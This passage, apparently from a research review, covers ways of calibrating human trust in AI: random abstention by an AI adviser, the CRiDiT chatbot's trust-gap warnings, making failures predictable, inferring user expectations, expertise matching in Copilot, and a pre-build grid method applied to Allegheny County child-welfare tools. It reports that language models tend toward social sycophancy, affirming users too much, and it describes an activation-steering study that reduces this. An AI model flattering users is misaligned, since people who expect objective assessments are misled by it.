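| Mental effort (1–5), high self-rated expertise | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental effort (1–5), everyone else | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between people who rated their financial expertise highly (the top 30% or so) and the rest. The fall in acceptance among the rest could be due to chance. People's accuracy before seeing the advice did not predict how they responded to abstention, so their response seems to have depended on how expert they felt.

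Abstention appears to have kept these self-rated experts from losing interest. When their first choice was poor, both groups of these experts initially accepted the AI's advice about equally often (61% and 57%). After the first abstention, those whose AI sometimes abstained accepted its advice 67% of the time, compared with 41% over the same period among those who always got advice. The researchers again attribute this to mental effort, but they estimate that reduced effort raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of 15.

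Each problem had two good options, and the AI's recommendation was always one of them, so switching to it only helped people whose first choice was poor. Self-rated experts seemed to accept more of this useful advice when the AI sometimes abstained, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.055). Abstaining also had a significantly more favourable effect on the accuracy of their final answers than on everyone else's (p = 0.036). These results are encouraging, but the analysis was exploratory, and a difference between two groups doesn't show how much the experts' own accuracy improved.

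The AI abstained at random, although participants had read that it would give advice when its input was likely to be useful. A real system that withheld its worst advice might therefore do more good. But if abstention makes people more willing to accept the remaining advice, they may also accept more bad advice. This experiment couldn't detect that harm because all the advice was sound.

### Measuring trust during a conversation

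Instead of treating everyone alike, a system could estimate how much each user trusts it and step in when they trust it too much or too little. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that tries to do this. At each step it calculates

gap = estimated human trust − estimated trustworthiness of the system,

with both estimates between 0 and 1. The estimate of human trust depends mostly on whether the user accepts the chatbot's answers, and partly on the user's ratings. If the gap is larger than a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, the chatbot warns that it can make mistakes and asks the user to verify its output. If the gap is equally large in the other direction, it tells the user that it generally performs well.

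Fifteen people used a chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law, over 144 recorded steps. A researcher secretly introduced flaws into some answers and had others corrected or explained. The standard warning had little effect. When it appeared alone, estimated trust stayed the same on 21 of the 26 steps where people supposedly trusted the chatbot too much.

Correcting an answer narrowed the gap between users' trust and the system's trustworthiness in all six cases of excessive trust, but partly because of how the gap is calculated. Suppose a user's trust is 0.88 and the system's trustworthiness is 0.49, a gap of 0.39. If a correction raises trustworthiness to 0.73, the gap shrinks to 0.15 even if the user hasn't noticed anything and is no better prepared for the next mistake.

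The chatbot's estimate of its own trustworthiness was also weak. It started at 0.925, a score from a general knowledge test, and changed only when the researcher recorded a problem or an improvement. As a result, the system classified every participant as trusting it too little before it had answered any questions. Its rules then called for encouraging them to rely on it more, so a product with the same flaw could cause the over-reliance it was meant to prevent.

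Ding and colleagues designed the study to find such problems, not to show cause and effect. They did not test whether the system helped people make better decisions.

### Making failures easier to predict

A developer can also change the model to fit users' beliefs, rather than changing the beliefs. In the earlier delegation example, the assistant succeeded on 67.5% of tasks overall, but a user who did the type B tasks herself, where the assistant was weak, could reach 77.5%. If the assistant had instead succeeded on 67.5% of each type, her best plan would have been to delegate everything, and she would have reached only 67.5%. Concentrating the failures where she can recognise them therefore raises her success rate by ten percentage points, although the assistant is no more accurate.

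This suggests developers should try to make a model succeed or fail consistently across similar tasks, and give users a simple description of where it fails. The arithmetic doesn't show how to train such a model or how much general ability developers might have to give up.

### Anticipating what users want from an answer

Other researchers try to make models better at inferring what kind of answer a user wants. This is the other sense of "expectation", and a model could give users what they want while leaving them just as wrong about its abilities.

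People don't always want the same thing from an AI as from a person. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) showed online workers questions phrased to invite reassurance. Workers who imagined one person asking another thought the asker wanted validation or emotional support in 94% of responses. Those who imagined asking an AI themselves expected such support in only 58% of responses, and objective information came up more often than in the first group. The wording may explain some of this difference, since one group judged what someone else wanted and the other what they themselves would expect. In a second task with more similar wording, people also expected more information from AI.

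Language models, by contrast, tended to assume that users wanted validation. Cheng and colleagues link this to *social sycophancy*, which means affirming users too much, for example by telling them they did nothing wrong. Someone who expects an objective assessment may trust this reassurance as if it were one.

The researchers asked models to score how strongly a user was seeking validation, information and so on. They then looked for directions in the internal activity of two Llama models that predicted these scores. While a model was writing, they shifted its activity along one of these directions:

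new activity = old activity + α × direction.

A negative α makes the model behave more as if the user were not seeking validation. This made its answers less flattering with little loss of quality on an automatic measure, whereas steering directly against flattery reduced quality much more. The negative α hardly helped with factual errors, and strengthening the model's assumption that users wanted objectivity backfired by making the answers vaguer. The researchers did not test whether anyone made better decisions with the adjusted answers.

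Models also have trouble guessing in more detail what users want. In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, researchers used follow-up messages from real conversations to infer what users had wanted. They then gave models only the first message and allowed up to ten guesses. The best model anticipated only about 40% of users' wishes.

The test was hard because it counted only what the first answer had failed to provide, which left out easily anticipated wishes that the answer had already met. Some users may also have realised what they wanted only after seeing that answer, in which case no model could have guessed it. The test used only GPT-4o and five small open models, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

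The researchers propose LENS, which adds a small trained component that passes information about a user's likely wishes to the main model. It raised satisfaction scores from 2.17 to 2.37 out of 5 for one model and from 2.39 to 2.50 for another. These gains are small, and GPT-4o gave the scores, so they measure satisfaction only indirectly.

### Matching the user's expertise

A model could also adjust its answers to how much the user knows. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) analysed 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. GPT-4 rated the expertise shown by users and Copilot on a five-point scale from novice to expert, and an automatic method estimated how satisfied users were. GPT-4 rated almost two thirds of users as novices and placed 77% of Copilot's responses in the top two levels.

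Users were less satisfied when Copilot's answers were below their own level of expertise, especially on complex tasks. Users at every level, including novices, tended to be more satisfied when Copilot showed a lot of expertise, though they wrote more when its level was close to their own. These results give more support for avoiding answers that are too basic than for simplifying answers for beginners.

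All of this evidence is correlational, as Palta and colleagues acknowledge. A bad answer may both look inexpert and annoy the user, in which case the mismatch in level isn't the cause of the annoyance. Novices may also be delighted with an expert-sounding answer that is wrong.

### Choosing a task the AI can do well enough

Some mismatches between what people expect of AI and what it can do are easier to prevent than to correct. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) proposes that, before building anything, teams compare the performance they can realistically expect with the performance the task requires. For example, a voicemail transcript is useful even with some errors, but a court transcript has to be nearly perfect.

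The researchers developed their method from 774 cases, 261 of which involved harm. It consists of seven grids. Three cover the main questions: whether the system will perform well enough to be useful, whether it will perform worse for some groups of people, and how serious its errors will be. The other four cover factors that help teams answer those questions, namely the quality of the data, important facts missing from it, how many errors users expect and tolerate, and how easily someone can detect and fix errors.

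Saxena and colleagues apply the grids to two systems in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Both use public records to predict whether a child will enter foster care. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps child welfare workers decide whether to investigate a report of maltreatment. Hello Baby identifies families with newborns who might benefit from extra support, which they can decline.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model assesses 1,000 families, 50 of whom will have serious problems. It flags 130 families, including 35 of those 50, so it is right about 89% of the families:

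| | If a flag leads to an offer of support | If a flag leads to an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 95 false alarms | Families get an offer they don't need | Families face a needless investigation |
| 15 misses | Families can still use services open to everyone | Children in danger may go without protection |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that Hello Baby could be useful with moderate performance, while the screening tool needed excellent performance that its developers could not realistically expect. Accuracy is hard to improve because the county's records are patchy, often out of date, and over-represent poor and minority families. The screening tool also predicts whether a child will be placed in foster care within two years, whereas welfare workers have to judge whether the child is safe now.

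They made this comparison years after the screening tool had drawn heavy criticism, so it doesn't show that a team using the grids beforehand would have reached the same conclusion. They also haven't tested whether the method helps teams choose better projects.

The method also depends on the team's own expectations of AI. A team that overestimates a model will place a risky project in a safe part of the grid, and one that relies on old impressions may reject a project that has become feasible. Saxena and colleagues discuss another case, in which a news site's AI put Star Wars films in the wrong order, and they say that ordering them correctly takes an understanding of time that is beyond language models. A team that still believed this in late 2026 would probably turn down work that current models could do. Testing a current model on a sample of the real task would give the team a better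 basis than its own impressions for placing a project in the grid.
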